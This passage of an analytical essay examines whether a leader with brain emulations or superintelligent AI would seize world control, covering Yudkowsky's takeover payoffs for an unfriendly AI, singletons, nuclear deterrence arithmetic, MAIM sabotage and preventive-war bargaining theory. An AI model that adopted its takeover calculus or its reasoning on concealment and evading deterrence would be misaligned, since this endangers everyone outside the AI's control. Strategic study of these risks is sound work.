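Yudkowsky's example in the same debate had no such middle course. He was describing an unfriendly AI, such as one that only wants as many paperclips as possible, that has just gained a decisive advantage and has no binding treaty with anyone. He gave a payoff of 10 for sharing technology and trading, and 1,000 for taking over the universe. If failure is worth nothing, takeover is the better choice whenever its chance of success is above 1%. That threshold fits an AI that values the last paperclip as much as the first, but a state with logarithmic utility would need better odds. If the state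 could have 10,000 units of resources by sharing, 1 million after a successful takeover and 1 after a failed one, takeover would be the better choice only if its chance of success were above about 67%.

Hanson replied that an AI would of course fight if "unfriendly" meant that it saw itself in a total war. Yudkowsky agreed that some minds would not harm or even interfere with anyone if they had the chance to take over. Yudkowsky's payoffs therefore apply to one kind of agent, and governments may not be of that kind. *Superintelligence* mainly discusses what an AI would do with such an advantage, while *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists takeover by the people who control superintelligent AI as a separate danger.

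### Buying more life

The case for diminishing returns is based on humans, whose wealth can buy only so much. Bostrom pointed out in his book that a billionaire doesn't live a thousand times longer than a millionaire. A richer emulation might live longer in proportion to its wealth. *Superintelligence 28*, another post from the reading group, summarises the worry that human returns to resources may diminish less in future if resources can buy time itself, instead of more entertainment than anyone has time to enjoy.

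Shulman and Bostrom describe how a digital mind on faster hardware could live through more subjective years in each calendar year. At low speeds the gain is close to linear, so doubling the hardware gives roughly twice as much subjective life. Further speed costs more as hardware approaches its technical limits. A ruler who expected to be scanned and run as a digital mind might therefore value his thousandth server farm almost as much as his first, though perhaps not his billionth.

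Even then, the leader might not be willing to gamble. Bostrom thought that most people would rather have 2,000 extra years of life for certain than a one-in-ten chance of 30,000, although the gamble offers 3,000 years on average. If he is right, extra years of life, like extra money, are worth less to people the more they already have. He offered no survey to support this, and nobody has ever had to make such a choice.

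Even when the ruler's mind can't run any faster, more hardware can run more copies of it. How much he gains from them depends on whether he regards every copy as himself. If he does, a billion copies may be worth a billion times as much to him as one. If he thinks of them as other people who resemble him, they add little to his own welfare, and he may even see them as competitors.

Rank is a different problem, because two people can't both be the richest, however much there is to share. But a leader that cares only about being first just needs slightly more than anyone else has, and perhaps some assurance that it will stay ahead.

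Idealists may have the least reason to be satisfied with a share. To a utilitarian, who wants as much total happiness as possible, a billion galaxies full of happy people are a billion times as good as one. A utilitarian government offered half of the universe would gamble on seizing all of it at much worse odds than a selfish government would accept. The strength of the temptation would depend on what it expected others to do with their half.

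Suppose the leading government thinks its rivals would use resources 80% as well as it would. An equal division is then 90% as good as a successful seizure, and a failed seizure, which leaves everything to the rivals, is 80% as good. If the attempt did no other harm, the government should try it when the chance of success is above 50%. But if the attempt also carried a 10% chance of destroying civilisation, a seizure that was otherwise certain to succeed would be only as good as an equal division. If the government thought its rivals would produce nothing of value, the same danger would raise the threshold only from 50% to 56%, so contempt for rivals' plans may be more dangerous here than greed.

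### Why a human group might hold back

In the fifth chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asked whether a project with a decisive strategic advantage would use it to form a singleton. He gave several reasons why a human organisation might not, mainly to ask whether the same reasons would restrain a superintelligent AI, and he thought most of them would not. Emulations lie somewhere between human organisations and superintelligent AI.

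One reason is that people don't usually want resources without limit. Bostrom observed that a person won't normally bet all her capital on an even chance of doubling it, and that a state won't risk all its territory for a 10% chance of ten times as much. But the average outcome of each bet equals what the gambler already has, so anyone with even slightly diminishing returns would refuse it. These refusals are therefore little evidence of what a state would do with a 95% chance of winning. A reader of Grace's post considered a similar bet, guessing that the United States would probably have declined if its nuclear monopoly had offered an even chance of hegemony or destruction.

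Bostrom also mentioned bounded utility, where no amount of resources can raise satisfaction above a fixed maximum. This protects against seizure much more than logarithmic utility does. Suppose a leader gets half of all possible satisfaction from its first 1,000 units, with utility *x*/(*x* + 1,000), and would have one unit left after a failed attack. If it is offered 1% of a million units, it should attack to get them all only if its chance of success is above 91%. If it is offered half, its chance of success should be above 99.9%.

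People also don't always seek the best outcome. They may settle for one that is good enough, or refuse to do certain things whatever the benefit. Bostrom added that they often seem to be acting out an identity or a social role. A president who thinks of herself as the defender of a constitution might never ask what her country would gain by conquering the world. An emulation of her would presumably have the same scruples. But the people who choose whom to scan can look for candidates who lack them, so an emulation's scruples protect outsiders mainly if the person giving the orders shares them.

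Uncertainty should also make a human group hesitate. Revolutions often succeed but then fail to deliver what their leaders promised, and nobody has ever ruled the whole world. Emulated advisers running at 100,000 times human speed could study the problem for 50,000 subjective years in six months. They could work through far more plans than any general staff, but they would see only six months of outside events, so they might become very confident without learning much about how foreigners would react.

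Bostrom thought that people who helped to exclude others from power might fear being excluded next, and so might prefer to keep the existing rules. The partners in the bloc that Forethought imagined had a similar fear. Copying weakens this fear, because a ruler with a reliable staff of copies doesn't need ambitious partners.

Bostrom's last reason is cost, including the moral and political consequences of killing people. Technology could weaken this reason more than any of the others. He imagined a country so far ahead that it could disarm all others by pressing a button, without hurting anyone and with hardly any damage. He also imagined one that could persuade most foreigners to give up their weapons through an extremely effective propaganda campaign. Many people who would never order a nuclear attack might press the button. For a human leader with emulations, then, the reasons that come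 from human psychology would mostly remain, while those that come from needing accomplices and having to kill people would weaken.

### What a little altruism could buy

A leader with sharply diminishing returns loses little by restraining itself, so even slight generosity could lead it to give others a great deal. Suppose that the leader's welfare and everyone else's both rise with the logarithm of what they have, and that the leader cares about the others a hundredth as much as about itself. It would then do best to give them about 1% of everything. If emulations had made the world economy a thousand times larger, that 1% would be ten times what the whole world produces today.

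*Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'* describes a compromise in which digital minds get almost everything, but the total is so much larger that humans may still be content with their small share. A leader and the rest of the world could divide the total in the same way.

Today's level of generosity would be enough if it lasted. Rich countries spend well under 1% of national income on foreign aid, but even 0.3% of an economy a thousand times larger than today's world economy would be three times current world output. Shulman was less hopeful because states already spend so little on foreigners, and he thought they would be especially likely to keep resources that could extend life. Governments also give some aid to win allies or discourage migration, and a leader that had disarmed everyone else would no longer need to do either.

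The arithmetic in favor of sharing also fails if the leader's returns don't diminish. If utility is linear on both sides, a leader that cares about outsiders a hundredth as much as about itself gives them nothing, because it values every unit of resources more at home. Digital minds could make this worse. Shulman and Bostrom suppose, for illustration, that the energy needed to keep one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. A leader that wanted to do good could then provide 120 times as much life by helping its own emulations, and those emulations could keep multiplying until no amount of help was enough. Foreign humans would have to rely on the leader's loyalty to biological humans, or on its belief that they had a right to their share.

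Even a reliable gift would leave outsiders dependent on the leader. A leader that intends to give them 1% of everything can disarm them first, so that it need not fear what they might do with it. Altruism protects outsiders' independence only if the leader values that independence for its own sake or doubts that its own generosity will last. Shulman warns that noble intentions might not last, which gives a leader that wants outsiders to be safe a reason to leave them able to resist.

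### The cosmic commons

A leader might also seize control without wanting anything for itself. The well-meaning groups that Shulman had in mind in 2008 might do it to stop others "burning the cosmic commons", a phrase from the title of Hanson's paper about colonising space. Nobody owns the resources there, so whoever arrives first can take them, and every colonist has a reason to burn more fuel to get there sooner. The race may use up much of what they are competing for.

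A standard economic model of contests shows how large the waste could be. If each competitor's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending, two equal competitors will together spend half the value of the prize, and ten will spend 90% of it. After expenses, each of the ten will gain 1% of the prize on average, whereas an enforced equal division would give each 10%.

Yudkowsky used this argument in "Singletons Rule OK", his reply to Hanson's post about total war. Without a central system of property rights, he expected most future agents to become little more than machines for grabbing territory and to spend enormous amounts of energy on defence and deterrence. He also argued that nobody could stop a sadist in a remote star system from torturing vast numbers of captive minds. He therefore thought any satisfactory future needed stable rules that held everywhere, whether or not a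 singleton enforced them.

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) gave another reason to fear unlimited competition. Emulations that can copy themselves freely might double their numbers within days, and a population that doubled every week would grow about 4.5 quadrillion-fold in a year. No economy could keep up, because an unchecked population grows exponentially, while even colonists spreading in all directions at the speed of light would add resources only at a rate proportional to the square of time. Incomes would fall until frequent copying became impossible, and any welfare programme that guaranteed everyone a minimum would go bankrupt.

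In such a world, minds that spent time on love, art or jokes might lose out to minds that only worked. The winners might not even be conscious. Bostrom said we have no strong reason to believe or disbelieve that evolution would take this course. But if it would, he thought only a singleton could prevent it, by controlling how future minds reproduce. A leader that accepted this argument could conclude that if it left its rivals independent, everyone, including the rivals, would eventually lose everything they cared about.

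One objection is that absolute power is the worse danger. A reader of Yudkowsky's post preferred contending powers, even with many casualties, arguing that a tyrant would eventually win control of any singleton and nobody would be left outside it to restore freedom. Another suggested that ordinary neighbours could deal with the sadist by threatening him together, but colonists whom competition had selected for rapid growth might not bother. A third commenter observed that a singleton can dissolve itself, while nobody can call back a wave of colonists. But the singleton's rulers would have to be willing to give up power, and a tyrant presumably would not be.

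Hanson was less hostile to a singleton than his language suggested. He agreed that people might want one if they could choose what sort it was, and said he might well join Yudkowsky's coalition if he accepted its assumptions. He worried about the total war that might be needed to create a singleton. Yudkowsky said that if no AI could improve fast enough to take over, he would try to have emulations set up a constitutional system under majority control.

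Both men could therefore accept common rules for space without a conquest. A treaty that divided unclaimed resources and limited copying would prevent the waste as well as conquest would, and nobody would have to trust a single ruler. A leader could prefer conquest on these grounds only if it believed that the others would refuse or break such a treaty, and that its own successors would use absolute power better than the others would.

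## Can rivals deter the leader?

A leader that preferred conquest to a treaty would still have to survive the war. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and a handful of warheads could destroy the largest cities of any country, including one full of emulations. To deter the leader, its rivals have to convince it that attacking would leave it worse off than accepting a treaty.

Suppose a seizure succeeds with probability *p*. Success leaves the leader better off than sharing by an amount *G*, and failure leaves it worse off by an amount *L*. The leader can expect to gain *pG* and to lose (1 − *p*)*L*, so if it is self-interested it attacks only when

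*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

If the leader would lose nine times as much from failure as it would gain from success, it needs a better than 90% chance of success for an attempt to be worthwhile. If the loss equals the gain, it needs a better than 50% chance, and if the loss is a ninth of the gain, better than 10%.

A leader can also win and end up worse off. If the rival's surviving missiles would do damage *C* even after a successful attack, the leader's net gain is only *G* − *C*, and once *C* is larger than *G*, attacking isn't worthwhile even if success is certain. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the debate about artificial superintelligence (ASI), distinguishes a decisive strategic advantage, with which a state is almost certain to win but may suffer heavy losses, from an overwhelming strategic advantage, with which its losses would also be small.

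A leader could therefore defeat deterrence by destroying or intercepting the rival's weapons, or by making the damage they do bearable.

### Finding and destroying the weapons

A state has a second-strike capability if it can answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one of its own. The security researcher Nikita Lalwani told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that a first strike is suicidal as long as both sides have this capability.

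Taking this capability away is hard because the leader has to destroy nearly every weapon. Suppose a rival has 300 warheads and the leader has a 99% chance of destroying each one. On average three survive, and the chance that none does is only 5%. If the leader also has missile defences that shoot down 99% of the warheads the rival launches, the chance that none lands rises to 97%, above the 90% threshold.

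That calculation treats each warhead as an independent risk, but one undetected submarine may carry dozens. It also assumes that the leader knows its own odds. If the leader is only 80% sure that its engineers are right about the plan, and expects disaster if they are wrong, its chance of success falls to 78%, and it should hold back.

Recent research on whether new technology could make such a strike possible is about AI systems, but it mostly applies to emulations too, because it concerns what an enormous and very fast research staff could invent. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* describes what the attacker would have to do. Mobile launchers are easy to destroy once the attacker has their accurate, current positions, but they are very hard to track for long enough. Silos don't move, but destroying one takes almost a direct hit, and their missiles can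 launch the fastest. A good missile defence would make up for an incomplete first strike.

In a chapter of the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon doubts that any amount of intelligence would be enough to overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent. An attack would require thousands of uncertain steps to go right, and the attacker could never rehearse them against the real target, so he doesn't see how even a superintelligent planner could reliably estimate the odds of success. The defender can also make an attack harder by multiplying decoys, keeping bombers in the air, and cutting its command systems off from outside networks. If new sensors made the oceans transparent, it could move its missile submarines to a large lake. If the leader built a perfect missile shield, it could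 smuggle bombs into the leader's cities, as traffickers smuggle drugs. Fearon makes an exception for an AI that could control people's minds, though he suspects that nuclear weapons would then be among the lesser worries.

The main reason to doubt that rivals can deter the leader is that the leader might advance too quickly for them to respond. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* points out that progress has always been slow enough for states to strengthen their forces in time, but that automated military research might put one state decades ahead. Defenders can also be very slow to build new weapons. According to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), the United States formally began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020, expects to finish it in 2031, and plans to keep the class in service until late in the century.

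But the leader has to build things as well. It would need sensors across the oceans to find every submarine, and factories and interceptors for a missile shield, however quickly emulations designed them. Fearon adds that new weapons require thousands of small decisions, and that the people involved disagree about them. This point is weaker against emulations, since copies of one loyal engineer would disagree less. Still, the simplest countermeasures take months rather than decades, and a nervous rival could adopt many before the leader had any emulations.

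A cyberattack would require less construction. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, which summarises the same interview, suggests that this may be the most plausible way to prevent retaliation. AI-guided missiles can't reach a bunker 700 metres underground, but the leaders inside need networks to send their orders. An attack on those networks might delay retaliation long enough for the attacker to destroy the mobile launchers and submarines. The attacker could not test this plan on the real target either, and its own cities would be at risk if the plan failed.

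A rival that feared such an attack could automate the decision to retaliate. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes automated systems, such as the Soviet Union's Dead Hand, that help ensure retaliation even if a first strike cripples a country's command network. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, as the leader's rivals would be. Automating retaliation would make seizing control less attractive but an accidental war more likely. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system mistakenly reported an American strike. The officer on duty judged it a false alarm, but an automated system might have treated the report as real.

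Nuclear deterrence protects only states that have nuclear weapons or an ally willing to use them on their behalf. Fearon expects AI to help armies take territory from states that have neither, much as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. A leader deterred from attacking Russia might still be able to disarm most of the world's countries.

### Retaliation the leader could bear

Fearon compares conflict between great powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares conflict since then to an auction in which each side can keep raising the risk of nuclear war, and the side willing to bear more risk wins. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, but Kim Jong Un would probably risk more to stay in power than Americans would to remove him. Copied minds might let the leader accept more risk than any rival would.

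In his 2010 paper, Shulman imagined two powers with weapons of mass destruction. Either could destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's own inhabitants. For inhabitants who care mainly about themselves, the attack would be a disaster, because each would face a 90% chance of death. But members of a superorganism who accept deletion as routine would consider the loss no worse than usual, and the survivors would build new hardware and copy themselves until the population recovered.

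A population reduced to a tenth of its size needs about 3.3 doublings to recover, which takes ten weeks if it doubles every three weeks. A leader that could recover this quickly would have much less to fear from war. If the loss from a failed attack were nine times the gain from a successful one, the leader would attack only with a chance of success above 90%. If quick recovery reduced that loss to the size of the gain, a chance just above 50% would be enough.

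For this to work, the survivors must be able to grow. Emulations stop when their computers lose power, and a country without chip factories might need years to double its hardware. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) describes the supply chains for the best AI hardware as so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. In some ways a digital population is easier to cripple than a human one. Delaney writes that a few high-altitude nuclear explosions could damage power grids and electronics across the United States and set AI development back by years. Such an attack would kill few people immediately but might stop most of a digital population from running, and the rival would need only a few surviving missiles to carry it out.

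The leader could easily protect its backups. It could hide thousands of disks around the world, in mines for example, because a stored file uses no electricity, and it would need only one surviving copy to start again. Hiding enough computers, power stations and factories to run the copies would take much longer, and rivals would be far more likely to notice.

Shulman expected the victor to rebuild with "the spoils of war", but a country the first strike has completely destroyed offers little besides land and minerals. A third power may also threaten the victor. If the leader began the war ten times as strong as a neutral nuclear state, it would end the war no stronger than that state, and that state might not give it ten weeks to recover.

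The aggressor in Shulman's example is made up entirely of copies, but a real leader would also have human citizens, whom nobody could restore. A government that cared about them would still regard a 90% loss as a catastrophe. A dictator who cared only about himself can already survive a nuclear war in a bunker, but he would then rule a wasteland. Copies would give him a workforce to rebuild it. To deter him, rivals would have to threaten things he couldn't copy, such as his bunker, power stations and chip factories. If he regarded a scan of his own brain as himself, threatening the bunker would deter him less.

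### Sabotage before the leader is ready

Rivals might prefer to stop the project before the leader can attack anyone. In a comment that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, Shulman noted that a foreign attack on the leader "would mean a nuclear war", as it would today. Because nuclear deterrence also protects the leader, its rivals need a way to stop the project without starting a war.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They think great powers would already behave roughly this way, and they want to make that behavior more predictable.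 They were writing about superintelligent AI, but a rival could threaten a server farm full of emulated researchers in the same way.

The name recalls mutual assured destruction, or MAD, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, objected that MAIM lacks MAD's clear trigger, a nuclear attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics are applying the wrong standard. MAD relies on the threat of revenge after an attack, while MAIM involves disabling a dangerous project in advance, as the United States has tried to do with Iran's nuclear programme. It can work even if the victim never learns who was responsible. This is a fair answer, though the original paper itself said that MAIM resembles MAD.

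Rivals first have to find out what the leader is doing. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that they can, because advanced AI needs data centres too large and hot to hide easily underground, and security at most AI laboratories is lax. States could later add inspections, partly carried out by AI. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds this circular, because a rival would use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, but without inspections it may not know when to carry out the threat. Emulations would be even harder to detect, because a data centre running emulated engineers looks the same from above as one running chatbots.

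Rivals then have to decide how much progress by the leader to tolerate. Hendrycks has suggested a threshold of thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research, with each generation designing the next. MIRI objects that this leaves almost no margin for error, since a state at that point might be very close to a decisive advantage. The leader could also approach the threshold in steps too small to justify an attack. Automation has advanced in roughly this way at Anthropic, where Claude came to write most of the new code with no obvious moment when a foreign government could have said that the company had gone too far.

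Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most forecasts allow months or years between automated research and superintelligence, and that vague threats can deter. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. The threshold is unclear, and nobody seems willing to test it. But a slight increase in the automation of a research project would be much harder to notice than a cyberattack that blacked out a country. It is also hard to know how much of the restraint from such attacks is due to the nuclear threat.

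The equivalent threshold for emulations is easier to state. The leader crosses it when it begins using copied researchers to improve emulation. But if computing power is not the last obstacle, that could happen almost as soon as the first emulation works, so rivals would have to act earlier, perhaps when the leader began building server farms or scanning brains. For AI, too, MIRI prefers early limits on making advanced chips or gathering them in data centres, even though this would delay useful AI.

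### Would sabotage be enough?

MIRI doubts that sabotage could do more than slow a project down. Developers who discover a corrupted model can go back to an earlier version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In two war games that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both projects continued more slowly, though MIRI admits that the sample is small. An emulation project could recover even more easily because it could restore its whole staff from a clean copy of one researcher's file, so saboteurs would have to attack the hardware.

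A delay could still matter a lot, because the leader's power depends on how far ahead it is. With capabilities doubling every three months, sabotage that erased half of a twelve-month lead would cut the leader's advantage from 16-fold to fourfold. This helps a rival close behind but does little for a country with no serious project of its own, which could not use the time to catch up. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that Russia, for example, might prefer open war if it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing the best models.

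Even effective sabotage may fail to deter. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argued in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a state that stops its project loses about as much as one whose rivals destroy it. This makes *L* in the inequality close to zero, so almost any chance of success justifies going ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a determined state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project and would fall behind while it did. They add that if it ignored repeated warnings, everyone would know it was hostile, and its rivals could justifiably consider "sober next steps".

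The reply largely concedes that losing the project is a weak threat, so the deterrent has to come from what might follow. MIRI describes this as a change from denial, which makes an action likely to fail, to punishment, which threatens retaliation even if the action succeeds. Punishment is usually more likely than denial to lead to a wider war.

Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to climb an escalation ladder, from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centres and then on other targets. Each step gives the leader a chance to back down, but the ladder works only if the lower steps can do real damage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only missile strikes would be left. To avoid this, Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to protect their projects so heavily that it looks like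 a drastic escalation. Delaney adds that those who favour MAIM might build data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people. A government might accept such advice if it feared its own project was dangerous, but would ignore it if it was planning to seize control. Heavy defences would therefore be useful evidence of such a plan, if rivals noticed them in time.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics often blame MAIM for dangers that any race would bring, such as a premature attack based on bad intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja are probably right that states would consider sabotage even if no one had named it. It is harder to know whether telling states to prepare for sabotage would make them calmer or quicker to attack.

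Delaney finds the basic logic of MAIM fairly convincing but gives it only about a 25% chance of playing out as described. That figure is the product of three estimates: a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that China would then take action that delayed American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. These are one person's guesses, and he notes that the last two affect each other, because China is less likely to act if it expects the United States to fight.

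Other proposals put less weight on threats. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr recommends mutual restraint and reassurance, along with greater resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States prepare to withstand whatever an AI-equipped adversary might do, without trying to win or slow the race. A rival that followed this advice against a leader with emulations would improve its second-strike forces. It would have to judge correctly which of its own weapons would survive a first strike, but would not have to work out what was happening inside the leader's server farms.

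### Dominance without an attack

A leader might never do anything that its rivals could answer with force. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* notes that superintelligence could shift the balance of power through enormous economic growth, without a wonder weapon. A leader with emulations could also shift the balance by outgrowing the rest of the world.

Fearon thinks growth by itself would threaten a nuclear state very little. Before nuclear weapons, a country needed a large economy or strong allies to defend itself. North Korea has neither the population nor the wealth to match its enemies, but its nuclear weapons make it too dangerous for them to invade. Even a leader that grew a thousandfold could not safely invade a rival whose nuclear missiles could still reach it.

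Economic growth would let a leader escape deterrence only if it brought much better technology as well as more money. A leader with 98% of world output, facing a rival with 2%, could spend a twentieth of its income on missile defence, which would be more than twice the rival's whole economy. But the United States already produces roughly a thousand times as much as North Korea, a far larger ratio than 49 to 1, and is still not safe from North Korean missiles.

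Rivals would also struggle to say what they were willing to fight over. A threat to use nuclear weapons is believable against an invader, but not against a country whose economy is growing too fast, since the rival would be risking its cities to prevent something that had not yet hurt anyone. The rival might even be getting richer itself, only more slowly than the leader. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that pursuing total dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war, and they expect international norms to come to reflect that view. Those norms may come to forbid a crash programme to build superintelligence, but they seem less likely to forbid a country from growing richer.

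Suppose that a rival's share of world output falls from 40% to 2% in ten equal proportional steps. The rival loses about 26% of its remaining share at each step. If a war that stopped the leader would destroy 90% of the rival's share, no single step is worth fighting over. But fighting at the start would have left the rival with 4%, twice what it has after ten steps of peace. The steps might include a ban on chip exports, a new network of ocean sensors or a claim to energy in space, and the leader could describe each as ordinary business.

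Nuclear weapons may therefore protect a rival's territory but not its future share of resources that nobody yet owns. The leader could take all of those resources while leaving every nuclear state alone inside its borders. The most likely exception is a missile shield that was close to working. Once it worked, the rival's nuclear threats would be worthless, so a rival that saw this coming would have a reason to act before the shield was finished.

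## Shifting power and expectations of war

A rival that bombed a missile shield before it worked would be starting a preventive war, fighting now because it expected to be weaker later. That explains the rival's motive, but not why the two sides could not make a deal, since the leader would presumably rather pay the rival than lose its factories. Bargaining theory gives conditions under which no payment is enough. The first power with emulations could face these conditions twice, once while it is pulling ahead and again when others are about to catch up.

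### Why a deal should beat a war

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) starts from the fact that war is costly. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100. The stronger has a 60% chance of winning all of it, and a war would cost each side 10. The stronger can expect 60 − 10 = 50 from fighting, and the weaker 40 − 10 = 30. Any division that gives the stronger state between 50 and 70 leaves both better off than a war. The range of acceptable deals is as wide as the two sides' combined costs, so some deal should exist whenever war costs anything.

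Several common explanations of war don't explain why states fight when they could settle the dispute with less waste. No world government stops states from attacking each other, but that only explains why war is possible. The stronger state may expect to gain by fighting, but it could demand the same gain without a fight.

Fearon thought two explanations for war were sound. One is secrecy, since a state may be stronger than it looks but proving this could help its enemy prepare. A leading power with a hidden army of emulations would have this problem, because a demonstration that frightened its rival into concessions would also prompt the rival to build decoys. The other is a commitment problem, in which a deal would benefit both sides but one will later have reason to break it.

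Two powers can't both have sole control of the world. But Powell (2006) argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* that a prize nobody can divide does not explain war, because the two states could draw lots for it, with the same odds as a war would give them, and avoid the destruction. The loser of the draw might fight anyway, which is again a commitment problem.

Better information doesn't always bring peace. Powell gives the example of Britain in 1939. As the British government learned more about Hitler's aims that year, it became surer that it would rather fight than satisfy him.

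### When no promise is enough

Suppose the leader and one rival divide a pie of size 1 every year. Each values next year's pie at 0.9 times this year's (economists call 0.9 the discount factor), so getting the whole pie every year forever is worth 10 today. A war settles the shares permanently and causes the rival a one-time loss of 0.3. The rival's strength, meaning the share it can expect to win in a war, is 0.5 today. If it fights now, it can expect half of 10, minus the loss of 0.3, or 4.7.

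Suppose the leader's emulations will cut the rival's strength to 0.05 by next year. A war then would be worth only 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 to the rival. The leader can offer the rival the whole pie this year but will have no reason to give it more than 0.2 next year. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 1.18, so the rival fights now. If the rival's strength will fall only to 0.45, a war next year would be worth 4.2 to it. Waiting is then worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 4.2 = 4.78, which is barely enough to keep the peace.

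This assumes that the rival will later get only its war value, the amount it could secure by fighting. Powell uses a looser limit, under which the leader can credibly promise anything that leaves the leader at least as well off as a war would. If the leader would also lose 0.3 in a war, it can promise a little more. The table gives the most the rival can get by waiting under each assumption. The rival fights if this figure is below 4.7.

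| Rival's strength next year | If it later gets only its war value | If the leader later pays all it can credibly promise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 4.78 | 5.32 |
| 0.40 | 4.33 | 4.87 |
| 0.25 | 2.98 | 3.52 |
| 0.05 | 1.18 | 1.72 |

War becomes unavoidable when the rival expects its strength to fall below about 0.44 on the first assumption and 0.38 on the second. Powell's general condition for war is

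*δM*₁(*t* + 1) − *M*₁(*t*) > *B* − [*M*₁(*t*) + *M*₂(*t*)],

where *δ* is the discount factor, *B* is the value of everything there is to divide, and *M*₁ and *M*₂ are what the rising and declining states could each secure by fighting. The left side is the amount by which the rising state's power grows in one period. The right side is what the two save by not fighting. Peace fails when power shifts by more than that saving, even if both sides know all the facts and neither is especially greedy.

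Fearon stressed that a declining state may go to war even if it does not fear an attack, because it fears the peace it will have to accept once the other side has grown stronger. The same reasoning applies when the leading power plans no conquest and only means to outgrow everyone else. Preventive motives seem to be common. Fearon cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who held that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war.

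Ordinary economic growth is too slow to meet the condition. If a side's strength is its share of the two powers' combined capability, a rival that starts level with the leader and grows three percentage points more slowly falls from 0.5 to about 0.49 in a year. The leader can easily compensate the rival for that loss. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) calls large and rapid economic shifts "exceedingly rare", but emulations could produce one. If the leader's capability doubled every three months while the rival's stood still, the rival's strength would fall from 0.5 to about 0.06 within a year.

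The damage a war would do matters as much as the speed of the shift. In the example, if the damage to the rival would exceed 4, or 40% of everything the two will ever have, the rival is better off accepting this year's pie even if it gets nothing afterwards. A nuclear war would probably do at least that much damage. If the leader has nuclear weapons, the rival therefore loses most of its temptation to attack openly, but it may still be tempted to try something less destructive, such as sabotage. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Mowshowitz thinks that a state about to face a rival's superintelligent AI might consider anything up to open war, because it would not know what was coming and might have no later chance to act.

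### Hiding the rise

Fearon pointed out that a rising state can avoid a preventive war by giving away some of the sources of its new strength. A leader could make peace credible in this way by giving the rival some server farms or emulations, so that the rival's strength fell only to 0.45. The two powers have 10 to divide and the rival will settle for 4.7, so the leader could keep up to 5.3, compared with an expected 4.7 if the rival attacked.

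But a leader that concealed its emulations for a year would do far better. It would take its usual half of the pie this year and everything except the rival's 0.2 from then on, together worth 9.32 today. Even if discovery means war, the leader should choose secrecy whenever it has more than about a 13% chance of going undetected.

The rival can work this out too. If it waits and the leader turns out to have no emulations, it keeps half the pie for good, which is worth 5. If it waits and the leader does have them, it ends up with 0.68. An attack today is worth 4.7 either way. So the rival should attack once it thinks there is a 7% chance that the leader is hiding emulations. A rival that attacked at exactly that level of suspicion would be attacking a leader without emulations about thirteen times in fourteen. If fighting reduced its payoff by 3 instead of 0.3, the rival should attack only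 if it thought the chance was above two in three.

Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro treat this kind of uncertainty as central to preventive war, according to Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*. A state has good reason not to seek more power if it knows that others will see it doing so and attack. Wars happen because others can't tell whether it is seeking more power. Their main example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when the Bush administration wrongly believed that Iraq had a nuclear programme. An emulation project would be at least as hard to judge from outside, particularly in a world already full of AI data centres.

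The example also assumes that one war settles everything. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, objected that the standard theory doesn't specify how fighting removes the commitment problem. The objection has some force here, because a leader whose server farms were bombed would still have the brain scans and know how to run them, so it could rebuild. A rival that wanted lasting safety would have to occupy the country or keep it disarmed, which means an attack meant to stop the leader from seizing control could end with the rival seizing control instead.

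### A lead that is about to expire

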